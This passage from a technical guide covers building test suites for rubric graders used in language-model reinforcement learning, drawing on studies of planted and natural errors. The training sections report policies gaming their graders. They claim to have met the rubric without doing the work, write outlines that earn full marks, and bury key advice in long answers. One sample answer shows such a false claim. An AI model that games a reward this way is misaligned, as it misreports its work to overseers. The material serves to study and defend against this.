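| Adversarial | 18.0% | 18.7% | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| *Accuracy on regular responses* | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

A developer who tested this grader only on irrelevant answers would have found almost nothing wrong with it. Accuracy on regular responses would not have revealed the problem either, since it hardly changed between settings and was highest without the program, where the grader was easier to fool. With 250 responses of each kind and about three criteria per response, some of the differences are small enough to be chance, such as the rise from 5.6% to 6.6%. The rise from 11.5% to 15.7% is less likely to be chance.

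The 5.6% for plausible wrong answers is less reassuring than it looks, because it combines a rate of 3.2% where a program made the comparison with 8.7% where the grader used its own judgement. The higher figure is the better guide for the invented example, since nearly everything in its rubric needs judgement. Most of the plausible wrong answers also presumably give a value that differs from the target, whereas the 26.5% variant barely differs from it.

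Yu and colleagues don't state what these percentages are shares of. They look like shares of criteria, not of responses, because each rate is split by type of criterion and the 95.0% matches the grader's accuracy per criterion elsewhere in the paper, where its accuracy on whole responses is only 87.3%. The error rate per response could be much higher. If a response failed three criteria and the grader had an independent 5.6% chance of crediting each, the response would earn some undeserved credit about 16% of the time. The denominator may also include criteria that a bad response still meets, in which case the false-pass rate on the criteria it fails would be higher.

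For three of the four kinds of bad response, the same model wrote the responses and labelled them. The fourth kind, adversarial responses, came from a separate search for weaknesses in the grader. The prompt supplied the question, the original response, the rubric and the kind of failure wanted. The model first rewrote the response so that it still looked natural. It then scored the result against every criterion as a strict human grader would, noting any value the response stated and giving a short reason for each score. The instructions allowed the bad response to meet some criteria.

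It makes sense to have the writing model label its own response, since it produced the response to contain a particular error. But the label may describe the intended error rather than the one in the response. Yu and colleagues therefore had two language-model judges check that each response matched its labels and showed the right kind of failure, and used a program to remove responses that accidentally contained the correct answer. They don't describe any human checks. If the writing model, judges and grader share a misconception, they could all agree on a wrong label. The filter may also remove some of the most useful responses, since a judge that can't detect an error even when given the label will probably reject the response.

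In one example from the audit, the right grade depends on how the criterion is worded. The question asks which part of a power station uses coal and water to make steam, and the answer is the boiler. The response describes the boiler at length, calling it the "main heat exchange vessel", but never names it. A language-model judge gave full credit because the description fitted. The extractor found no name, so the program gave no credit. Yu and colleagues treat the judge's verdict as a mistake, but a teacher might not, unless the criterion said that the answer must name the part.

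### Rules, free rewriting and a faulty token limit

Developers can also insert errors without a language model, using a program that changes a number, swaps a name or adds a "not". Such rules produce a narrow range of errors, and some of them read unnaturally. No simple rule would produce the 87% variant, whose only fault is a missing condition. But rules have a big advantage in that a program can check whether they worked.

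*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes what can happen without such a check. In software engineering, a test oracle is a mechanical way to decide whether an output is correct. The study began as a comparison of language-model judges in Turkish and English. For each Turkish passage, a model wrote one answer faithful to the text and one that contradicted it, and three judges had to choose between them. One judge, GLM, had a selection accuracy of 0.64 on the Turkish items, compared with 0.96 on an English benchmark.

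The 32-point gap held up in every test Ballı tried. It first appeared with 50 items and remained with 500. GLM's training data, which its developers had reported was mostly Chinese and English, was a plausible cause. Ballı then ran a controlled experiment, replacing DeepSeek, which had written the items, with Gemini. GLM's accuracy was 0.61 on the DeepSeek items and 1.00 on the Gemini items, which seemed to show an interaction between the model writing the items and the model judging them.

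All of this happened because the code for writing items and the code for judging them shared a limit of five tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That is enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B", but it cut DeepSeek's wrong answers to about two words. Ballı eventually read the items and found that 81.0% began with a truncated pleasantry like "Of course", 12.2% were exact copies of the right answer, and 6.8% were other fragments. With a separate limit for writing, 98.8% of the wrong answers were valid and GLM's accuracy rose to 1.00.

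In a validation suite, a fault like this would distort the false-pass rate in both directions. When a grader correctly passed a copy of the right answer, the suite would record a false pass. Two-word fragments would make the rate look too low, because nearly any grader fails them. The same fault altered a real effect in Ballı's data. DeepSeek, which also served as a judge, seemed to prefer plain text to text with a bullet point when answers were one or two words long, but preferred the bullet point when they were longer.

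Before reading any items, Ballı measured the wrong answers and found that DeepSeek's averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45, but supposed that very short answers were especially hard for the weakest judge. Ballı concludes that only reading the items exposed the fault, and that statistics on the judges' behaviour could not have done so. This is true of the judges' scores, but the answer lengths were already a clue. A length check is worth running, as long as somebody reads the items when the lengths look odd.

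Ballı planted a similar fault in a rule-based set. A program that was supposed to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences silently skipped 20 of them. Comparing each new sentence with the original caught all 20 with no false alarms, at no cost. This was one easily caught kind of fault in one small set. The comparison shows only that the text has changed, not that it is now wrong. If a program changed 1,000 people to 2,000 in the invented example and updated all the other counts to match, the answer would differ from the original but still be correct, because 36 / 134 is also about 27%.

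A mixed method has some of the advantages of both. The developer writes the numbers in the base answer as formulas, changes one formula, and has a program recalculate everything that depends on it. The language model only puts the new figures into words. For the 26.5% variant, the program would replace 0.98 × 0.05 with 0.05 wherever it occurs, and could then confirm that 50, 68 and 26.5% all appear in the text. The model still has to rewrite freely to insert errors that don't involve numbers. Gunjal and colleagues had their model list the text it added and removed, which helps with such errors if a program checks the list against the two texts.

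### Reading the items

Where no mechanical check exists, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items in full before calculating any results. The reader should do this separately for each model that writes items, each language and each prompt, because the fault in the Turkish set affected only one of two writers. To have probability $C$ of seeing at least one faulty item when a share $p$ of them are faulty, the reader needs

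$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

To have a 99% chance of including at least one faulty item, a sample needs 13 items if 30% are faulty, 21 if 20% are, and 44 if 10% are. Ballı also suggests reporting the average length of the items, the share that copy the original, and the share that are fragments or begin with a conversational opener. If 10% or more are malformed, the developer should fix the problem or drop that group before going further.

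The protocol works well for finding a broken generator, but it is not strict enough to confirm that the labels in a suite are correct. If twenty items show no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence), and finding a 5% fault rate with 99% confidence would take 90 items. Mislabelled items are also harder to spot than truncated answers, because a harmless edit labelled as an error looks like any other variant until somebody works through it. For a suite of 200 variants, it is sensible to read every one.

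### Flaws that nobody planted

The label for a correctly planted error is still misleading if the base answer already had faults. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether language models review work better when a different model wrote it. The study used 30 pieces of work in Korean: code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, according to the study's logs, and then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. It also recorded each error's location, original and altered text, type, severity, description and correct answer. These details are sensible to record, but nobody else checked the planted errors or looked for others.

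The scoring program compared each reviewer's findings with these records and counted any finding that matched none of them as a false positive. A reviewer would therefore lose marks for correctly reporting a defect that was there before the errors were planted. Song acknowledges this but didn't check how often it happened. It could have happened often, since reviews by models other than the writer produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error. The reviewers rated more than half of these as major or critical, though they may have been wrong. The program could also give undeserved credit, because it accepted a finding with the right line number even if the finding described a different problem.

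The same rule would penalise the better grader if it were applied to rubric graders. Suppose the base answer in the invented example already gave 87% after two positive tests without requiring their errors to be independent, and nobody had noticed. A grader that withheld the second-test points would be right, but the suite would record a false fail. Every variant made from that base answer would have the same problem, so an hour of checking it can prevent ten or twenty bad labels. When a strong grader disagrees with a label, it is worth having an expert recheck the label before counting the disagreement as an error.

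Song's results also show why a language model makes a poor sole reviewer for step 6. In a fresh session, the model that had planted the errors found only about 27% of them per review. GPT-5.4, given the same prompt, found about 40%. In the first run, one review by each model found a combined 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by the model that had planted them found 64. This supports using a different model as a second reviewer, although the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The scoring program may also have missed some correct findings, because it looked for Korean keywords and many of the reviews were in English. The two models together still missed 65 errors. Some of those may be very subtle and others may not be errors at all, and telling them apart requires an independent check.

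Human reviewers are better at noticing that something is wrong than at identifying the error. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 pieces of reasoning by GPT-5. They checked by hand that each piece contained exactly one error. They planted errors because natural ones are hard to control across different formats. Fifty people recruited from university classes then judged flawed and correct reasoning in six formats.

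Participants flagged 92% to 96% of the flawed examples, depending on the format. They also flagged 8% to 21% of the correct examples. When they pointed to a step in a flawed example, it was the right one 95% of the time for plain step-by-step reasoning but only 52% of the time for reasoning built on a reusable template. These percentages come from small groups, often about 25 judgements, and experts would presumably do better. Still, a blind reviewer who says only that a variant is wrong hasn't confirmed the planted error, so in step 6 the reviewer is also asked to locate it. Lim and colleagues also had participants choose the type of error from a list that included types nobody had planted, which helps to distinguish people who found the error from those who only suspected one.

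## Mistakes collected from the policy's own answers

Sampling the policy's answers yields errors it actually makes, in its own wording, but finding and labelling them takes most of the effort. The suite also includes only errors that reviewers notice, a bias that planting errors avoids.

### Sampling and labelling the answers

1. Draw many answers, say 16, to each of a few hundred training prompts. Use the same instructions, length limit and temperature (a setting that controls how much the answers vary) as in training.
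2. Run the grader under test and a stronger grader on every answer, and store the verdict on each criterion.
3. Choose candidates for labelling. Take answers where the policy's samples contradict each other or the two graders disagree, and add a random selection of the rest.
4. Give each candidate to two experts, who judge every criterion without seeing the graders' verdicts or each other's. A third expert settles any differences.
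5. Put the answers that fail at least one criterion into the suite as flawed variants, and keep some fully correct ones as controls.
6. Record which version of the policy wrote each answer, how many of the 16 samples made the same mistake, and the reason for choosing it.

Suppose nine of the 16 answers to the invented question arrive at 27%, five at 95% and two at 26.5%. Comparing the figures identifies the seven that differ from the majority as worth checking. Comparison can't reveal a mistake that all 16 answers make, though if the grader always passes that mistake, it doesn't affect which answers GRPO favours. For example, if every answer gives 87% after two positive tests and none mentions independence, the figures agree and no answer is flagged for checking.

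Comparing graders can find some of these errors. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, a study from June 2026, three strong judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) mostly made different mistakes. The overlap between their errors averaged 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on records of coding agents at work. If those figures are shares of all the criteria that at least one of two judges got wrong, comparing the two would expose about 84% of the errors on reports and 79% on coding, but not the mistakes both judges make.

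Running one grader several times and looking for changed verdicts is less useful. In the same study, majority voting improved accuracy for the first three to five votes and very little after that, because more votes can't correct an error the grader makes every time, which is also the kind a policy can learn to exploit.

An answer collected this way has no matched good answer, but an expert can make one by repairing the collected answer. For an answer that reports 95%, the expert would add the prevalence, correct the figure and leave everything else alone. The repaired version serves as a control, as the base answer does for a planted error. Policy answers often contain several errors, so it helps to repair the errors one at a time and keep each version.

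### Errors that no reviewer notices

Suppose the grader under test gives credit for 1,000 criteria, and a stronger grader agrees on 900 of them. Experts check the 100 disagreements and find 60 undeserved credits. They also check a random 90 of the 900 agreements and find two more, which suggests about 20 in the whole 900. The estimated total is therefore 80, a quarter of which both graders missed. A suite built only from disagreements would omit that quarter, so its false-pass rate would not measure the errors that are hardest for graders to detect. The estimate of 20 is rough because it rests on only two errors, but it could not be made without the random sample.

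The experts miss errors too. If two of them review the same answers independently, the overlap between their findings gives an idea of how many errors neither has found. Say the first reviewer finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, then the 30 they found are half of the total:

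$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of errors each reviewer found, and $m is the number they both found. Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 remain unseen. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

The estimate assumes that an error missed by one reviewer is no harder than average for the other to find. Subtle errors break this assumption. Suppose the answers also contain 25 errors that neither reviewer has the training to spot, such as hidden assumptions of independence. The counts are still 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 85. The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on arithmetic and the other on clinical advice, they will share few findings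 even when together they have found nearly every error. For a suite of subtle errors, the estimate is more likely to be too low, so it is safer to treat the estimated 10 missed errors as a minimum.

Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds reduces the number of errors they both miss. A developer can also plant errors among the answers and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 24 of 30, they probably also miss at least a fifth of the natural errors, provided those are no easier to see than the planted ones.

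### What it costs to label natural errors

Much of the early work on natural errors used mathematics, where wrong answers are easy to collect because a program can compare the final answer with a known one. But *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the source of the PRM800K data set, points out that a program that checks only the final answer will accept a solution that reaches it by faulty reasoning. This method therefore misses a kind of error that matters a lot for graders. The same check would probably accept the 26.5% variant.

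For PRM800K, labellers marked the steps of each solution and stopped at the first wrong one, partly to simplify a comparison between two training methods. Stopping early also saves work, but it works badly with a rubric. A labeller who stopped at a wrong figure in the first paragraph would not judge whether the advice in the last paragraph deserved its four points.

ProcessBench, from December 2024, also requires a grader to find only the first error. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe it as a set of natural solutions by weak to medium-strength models, labelled by people, with only about a tenth of its questions open-ended. They wanted harder material for their own set, so they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each write one solution to each of 80 recent Olympiad-level problems. After dropping some responses, they had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Mathematical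 experts judged each step with the official solution at hand, and three rounds of review followed. The work took more than 500 hours, or at least two and a half hours per solution.

Pandit and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or followed from an earlier one. By this strict rule, 780 of the 1,860 steps were wrong, yet the weaker graders they tested accepted nearly every step. One process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 at finding the first error in ProcessBench but only 37.3 here. Both sets consist of natural errors, so the drop shows how much such errors can vary in how hard they are to detect. A developer who collects the policy's mistakes on easy prompts may build a suite that nearly any grader can pass.

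The dropped responses included some with a few long, dense steps and some with degenerate output. Dropping them is reasonable for a mathematics benchmark but could be a mistake for a validation suite, because if the policy sometimes writes dense or broken answers, the grader will have to score them.

The study of judges in agentic tasks is closer to rubric grading, because people labelled one criterion at a time. The researchers took existing rubrics for research reports and coding tasks, and either reused outputs released by earlier projects or generated new ones with several models. They tested nine professional annotation teams on a pilot set and hired the most accurate team for each field. A separate internal group then labelled everything again. The two sets of labels agreed on 90.4% of the 2,458 criteria, and the researchers rechecked every disagreement.

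They estimate the work at about 500 hours, or $24,500 at the market rate they cite, which comes to about 12 minutes and $10 per criterion. The time needed to find errors depends heavily on how often the outputs fail. In the research reports, 61% of the criteria went unmet, so a developer would need to label about 330 criteria to find 200 failures, which would take roughly 65 hours at 12 minutes each. In the coding records, only 17% went unmet, so the developer would need to label about 1,160, which would take roughly 235 hours. The coding estimate is probably too low because those records were about seven times as long.

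A single set of labels would not have been accurate enough to test the best judges. The internal group had a balanced accuracy of 86.2% on coding when measured against the final labels, while GPT-5.4 reached 89.4%. The group's own labels helped determine the final ones, so its figure is, if anything, too high. The two groups agreed on about 2,220 criteria, and the researchers don't describe rechecking those. If both groups missed the same subtle failure, the benchmark counts it as a success, and a judge that spots it is scored as wrong.

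The researchers also removed criteria that combined several independent conditions, to make the labels more reproducible. This leaves a common grading error untested. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 36% of the undeserved credit in their training runs came from graders accepting part of a compound criterion. The second-test criterion in the invented example is compound, since it requires both the advice and the warning. A developer can split such a criterion in two before training, but if the training rubric keeps it whole, the suite must test it as a single criterion.

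### When the reference answer is wrong

Collecting real attempts tests the rubric and the reference answer as well as the grader. Suppose one of the policy's answers meets all four criteria in the invented example but adds that a negative second test rules the disease out. That is false, because a negative result leaves about a 4% probability of disease, but no criterion covers it. A grader that awards 15 points has applied the rubric correctly, and the rubric needs another criterion. Recording the case as a false pass would lead the developer to look for a better grader instead of fixing the rubric.

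*RubricCraft* turns this into a method for writing rubrics. A language model drafts a rubric, applies it to real attempts at the task, and looks for differences between attempts that no criterion captures. In the paper's illustration, one attempt at a spreadsheet fills a column with formulas and another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers. Only the formulas will update when someone edits the sheet, but a rubric that checks only the totals gives both attempts the same score.

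The researchers tested the method on 259 spreadsheet tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 had attempted. They called an output wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it was supposed to change matched the reference workbook, which gave 312 wrong outputs. The grader passed 29.5% of these with the RubricCraft rubrics and 42.6% with rubrics that the same model had written from the task and the starting workbook alone. The grader and its instructions were the same in both cases, so a suite of natural errors can reveal a weak rubric as well as a weak grader.

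The difference cannot all be credited to testing against attempts, however. The RubricCraft rubrics came from a more detailed prompt, and their writer could also see how the reference workbook differed from the starting one. Repairing the rubrics against a single model's attempt had little effect. On Astra's 105 wrong outputs, the first drafts passed 32.7% and the repaired versions 32.1%.

Attempts from all three models led to different repairs, and these rubrics passed more of Astra's wrong outputs, 40.6%, though some of those outputs may have been right. The researchers had AI agents audit 19 repairs that the single attempt had not prompted. The agents judged 11 to be improvements, four to be neutral and four to be steps backwards, including repairs that accepted a mistake all three models had made. They also found that the reference workbook was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks.

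These are agents' judgements about a small group of tasks, chosen because the models' attempts had exposed a problem in them, so they are weak evidence of how often references are wrong in general. But they show why a developer shouldn't label answers just by comparing them with a reference. If the reference for the invented question gave 95%, every answer with the correct 27% would enter the suite as an error. When several models disagree with a reference, an expert should recheck it, but the models' agreement doesn't prove the reference wrong. Three models could easily all report 87% after two positive tests and leave out the condition.

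The form in which the grader sees an answer also affects the score. In one RubricCraft task, GPT-5.6 treated the whole $15,900 final payment on a bond as interest and reported a gain of $15,825, while the reference answer was $825. The submitted file contained formulas without calculated values, and the grader gave it full marks. After the researchers recalculated the file, the same grader with the same rubric gave it 2.7 out of 4 and identified the errors. Across the RubricCraft rubrics, recalculating lowered the pass rate of Astra's wrong outputs by 16 to 18 percentage points. The suite should therefore present each answer exactly as the grader will see it during training.

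### How training changes the policy's mistakes

A suite collected before training contains the mistakes of a policy that the grader has never rewarded. To measure what happens during training, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions, running each field once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they had the model answer 300 test questions per field and compared the training grader's verdicts with those of three frontier models.

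Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only the criteria for which the policy has just started to receive credit:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose an answer to the invented question newly gains credit for the assumptions (2 points) and the second test (4 points), and all three models reject the credit for the second test. The rate for that answer is 4/6, or 67%. The researchers regard the rate as a lower bound because a credit counts as a mistake only if all three models reject it, although the models can also be wrong.

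With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so by the end most of the credit the policy newly received was undeserved. With the stronger grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise when trained against the weak medical grader.

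The shares of the three grader failures described earlier hardly changed during training. This suggests that early samples already contain the right kinds of error and that training mostly produces more of them. But these categories describe why the grader failed, so they may hide changes in what the policy writes. For example, a vague answer and one that falsely claims to be complete could both count as "credit for unstated content".

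In *OPD Before RL*, the policy's writing changed a great deal. The researchers compared ways of preparing a policy for reinforcement learning on science questions. One group of policies first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric. These were the policies that came to claim they had met the rubric. In the invented example, such an answer might read:

> The probability is about 27%. This answer uses the prevalence correctly, states all relevant assumptions, and gives complete advice on confirmatory testing.

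The figure is right and earns five points. The other ten points require a derivation, assumptions and advice that the answer never gives. A grader that accepts the second sentence without checking it still awards all 15.

By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for claims of this kind. The researchers regraded the flagged answers with the same grader model, but told it to quote supporting text and not to reward bare claims. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the grader could detect most of these failures once it had suitable instructions. A few such answers in a validation suite might have prompted the researchers to change the instructions before training began.

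The form of the exploit depended on the policy's earlier training. The larger model had instructions to maximise the rubric score, and the researchers suspect that its answers contained claims of success that the policy learned to copy. In a separate run without that instruction, the policy learned to write outlines instead. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and received full marks. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of its answers as possible outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. When the researchers prepared the policy with their own method, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its answers at step 600.

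*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports another pattern, this time from medical training. After training on a weighted checklist, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote answers four times as long. Its score on the type of rubric it was trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one emergency case, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared more than 2,000 characters into the answer. The researchers attribute the decline more to how the checklist adds up points than to the grader, but the answers also became harder to grade consistently. On about a quarter of all the physicians' criteria, a judge from the training grader's family passed the untrained model's answer while a different judge failed it. After training, this happened on nearly half. A test set of short answers from early in training would not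 test whether a grader can handle important advice buried in a long answer.

### When to sample

| Source of the answers | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The policy before training | Mistakes the grader will meet at the start | Few of the mistakes that training encourages |
| Later checkpoints of an earlier run | Mistakes that training has already encouraged | They reflect the earlier grader and preparation |
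| A trial run against the new grader | Mistakes that this grader rewards in this policy | It costs computing time and needs repeating if the grader changes |
| The highest-scored of many early samples | Rare mistakes that the grader already passes | It can't find what the policy almost never writes |

Later checkpoints are worth using whenever they exist, because they require only sampling and labelling. They can still miss exploits, however. Policies trained with the same kind of reward produced both the outlines and the claims of compliance, but a developer who had collected only the outlines would have had no examples of the claims.

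The training score is little help in choosing among checkpoints because it tends to keep rising while the policy exploits the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no stronger grader. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, this signal closely followed the score from the three frontier models. With the weak graders, it peaked partway through training and then levelled off or reversed, so checkpoints after the peak are a good place to look for exploits.

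A trial run is the most direct test, because the policy searches for the grader's weaknesses in the same way as in the real run. The trial can be short, since in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader, 39% of newly earned credit was already undeserved at the first measurement. But a short run may miss behaviour that takes hundreds of steps to become common, as the claims of compliance did. One trial is also not enough to clear a grader, because if the developer corrects the grader afterwards, the policy may find a different weakness in the next run.

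A developer can find answers that fool the grader without training the policy, by sampling many answers and picking the highest-scored. Suppose one early answer in 500 claims to meet the rubric without doing the work. A group of 16 answers has only a 3% chance of containing one, but a batch of 1,000 has an 86% chance. Batches of that size are feasible for a limited number of prompts. *Let's Verify Step by Step* generated 1,860 solutions per problem to test how well reward models could choose among them. Good answers will also score near the top, so the developer still needs a stronger grader to pick out suspicious ones and experts to label them. The resulting answers reveal kinds of failure, but they can't be used to calculate the grader's ordinary false-pass rate because they were selected for fooling it.

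Developers can also imitate later mistakes by editing early answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by about one point. Naming a specific item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the reward by only 0.9. A policy could therefore gain reward by dropping the advice and adding a name, and the developer could see this before training taught the policy to do it. However, these errors are planted, and the researchers modelled them on what trained policies had already been doing, so someone still had to look at the late answers first.

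## Are planted errors easier to detect than the policy's own?

The evidence suggests that graders will often miss the policy's own mistakes more frequently than planted errors, particularly when the policy is a strong model. But some planted errors are harder to detect than natural ones, and most of the relevant experiments tested something other than a rubric grader. The difference matters because if graders missed both kinds about equally often, developers could use planted errors to estimate the rate of false passes during training, and skip most of the work of collecting and labelling real mistakes.

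### Splitting the gap in two

The gap is the false-pass rate on policy errors minus the false-pass rate on planted errors. When it is positive, a suite of planted errors makes the grader look better than it will be in training.

Suppose a developer plants 400 errors in answers to questions like the invented one, then sorts a set of labelled policy errors into the same three types:

| Type of error | Planted errors | Grader misses | Share of planted errors | Share of policy errors |
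|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 200 | 4 (2%) | 50% | 20% |
| Omission | 100 | 12 (12%) | 25% | 50% |
| Unsupported claim | 100 | 4 (4%) | 25% | 30% |

The grader misses 5% of the planted errors (20 of 400) and 22% of the policy's own errors, a gap of 17 percentage points.

Some of the gap arises because the planted errors have the wrong mix. Half of them are calculation errors, which the grader nearly always catches, whereas half of the policy's errors are omissions. If the planted errors had the policy's mix, the grader would miss

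$$0.2 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 12\% + 0.3 \times 4\% = 7.6\%$$

The mix therefore accounts for 2.6 points of the gap. The other 14.4 points come from differences within types, such as the grader missing the policy's omissions more often than planted ones. In general, let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the shares of type $t$ among planted and policy errors, and let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the grader's false-pass rates on them. Then

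$$\underbrace{\sum_t q_t b_t - \sum_t p_t a_t}_{\text{gap}} = \underbrace{\sum_t (q_t - p_t)\,a_t}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_t q_t\,(b_t - a_t)}_{\text{within types}}$$

Demographers split differences in death rates between two countries in the same way, with age groups in place of error types.

The two parts need different remedies. A developer can correct for the mix of errors by reweighting the results or planting more omissions. Neither helps with the other 14.4 points, because more planted omissions of the same kind would be just as easy to catch as the existing ones.

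The exact split depends on which rates the developer reweights. Suppose the grader misses 10% of the policy's calculation errors, 28% of its omissions and 20% of its unsupported claims, or 22% overall. Weighting these rates by the planted mix gives 17%, so 5 points now come from the mix and 12 from differences within types. Both calculations are legitimate, but the version in the formula is more practical because it needs only an overall false-pass rate for the policy's errors, which may be too few to estimate a rate for each type. Its results are still rough because omissions contribute 6 of the 7.6 points, and with 12 misses in 100, the true miss rate for omissions could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%.

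The split between mix and within-type differences also depends on how broad the types are. A planted omission might delete the whole statement of assumptions, which the grader can catch by noticing that none are stated. The policy might instead give 87% after two positive tests without saying that this assumes the tests are independent. Both errors are omissions, so a difference in how easily the grader detects them counts as within-type, but it would count as part of the mix if omissions were divided into two narrower types. A large within-type difference is therefore a reason to read the errors and define the types more narrowly before attributing the difference to planting.

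### Detectors that learned from planted errors

Goyal and Durrett (2021) found a gap of this kind well before developers used rubrics as rewards. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, they trained small classifiers to detect factual errors in news summaries. They planted some errors with a program that swapped names, numbers and pronouns or added a "not". For others, they took the tenth-best rewording from a paraphrasing model and assumed it contained a mistake.

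The classifiers scored between 91% and 98% on planted errors they had not seen in training, where guessing would score 50%. On real model-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, they scored between 64% and 77%. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, they scored between 51% and 54%, which is barely better than guessing.

A different mix of errors probably explains much of this. The researchers sorted the errors in 100 of the BBC summaries by hand and found that 60% introduced information that was not in the article. The planted errors had a very different distribution. Classifiers trained on 2,000 human-labelled examples of the BBC errors could detect them, with the best reaching 78.7%. But none of these classifiers scored above 55.9% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so natural errors from one setting can be a poor guide to those in another.

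Natural errors from other models were a better substitute. When Goyal and Durrett trained on only other summarisers' errors, accuracy on a summariser's own summaries changed by less than three points in either direction. All the summarisers were trained on the same BBC data, so the result may not extend to models with very different training. Still, a developer who can't yet sample the policy could try collecting mistakes from similar models on the same prompts.

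Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a much sharper drop, even though they had modelled their planted errors on real ones. They wanted to teach models to correct themselves without reinforcement learning, and used four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles:

1. They trained a model on correct worked solutions and studied the kinds of mistake that such models still made.
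2. They wrote a program to imitate those mistakes, for example by dropping a carry or changing a digit.
3. They trained another copy of the model on a mixture in which a fifth of the solutions contained planted errors. After each error came the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.
4. They gave this copy solutions that stopped just after an error and checked whether it continued with that sentence. Some of the errors came from the program, and others from the model trained only on correct solutions.

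On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5 on multiplication, where it recognised 100% of the planted errors and 78% of the natural ones, but the share of errors it went on to correct still fell from 99% for planted errors to 40% for natural ones.

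For multiplication, unrealistic errors probably don't explain the drop. The researchers took 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 errors at the same point in each solution. The exact natural error appeared at least once in over 95% of cases. One match in 10,000 is a low bar, but for about 70% of Qwen2.5's errors and 30% of gemma-3's, the program produced the exact error more than 15% of the time. Qwen2.5, whose errors the program imitated more closely, also had the smaller drop. This is weak evidence that closer imitation helps, because it comes from only two models and Qwen2.5 is a specialist in mathematics. The coverage figures don't apply to Sudoku.

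The difference is probably due to where the errors occur. The program placed errors at random steps, most of which the model could presumably do correctly. But if the model checks one of its own errors by redoing the step, it may get the same wrong result. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the error exactly. A model may therefore find it much harder to notice a carry it dropped itself than one dropped by the program.

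A rubric grader would probably show a smaller drop. These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and had trained on about 100,000 wrong steps from the same program as the planted errors in the test. They were also continuing a solution as if it were their own, with no rubric to check it against.

Training on planted errors had a similar effect on CriticGPT, a much larger model. McAleese and colleagues found that the version trained by reinforcement learning alone did better, relative to ChatGPT, on inserted bugs than on natural ones. They say it learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

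In all three studies, the detector had learned from planted errors before the test. A general-purpose model that is only prompted to grade has had no such training, so we can't infer from these results how much its detection rate will differ between planted errors and the policy's own. The results are a clearer warning for anyone who trains a grader on planted errors and then tests it on similar ones.

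### Deliberate and accidental bugs

A test without this problem would use models that had not trained on either kind of error. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, came close to one. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to 128 software projects and produced bugs in two ways. In one, they told the model to break something. In the other, they asked it to add a new feature without disturbing what already worked, and kept the result if an existing test failed. Other sets of bugs came from undoing changes that human programmers had made, and from a combination of editing rules and rewriting by language models. Three models then tried to fix the bugs:

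| Share of bugs fixed | Undone human changes | Rules and model rewriting | Deliberate bugs by Claude | Accidental bugs by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

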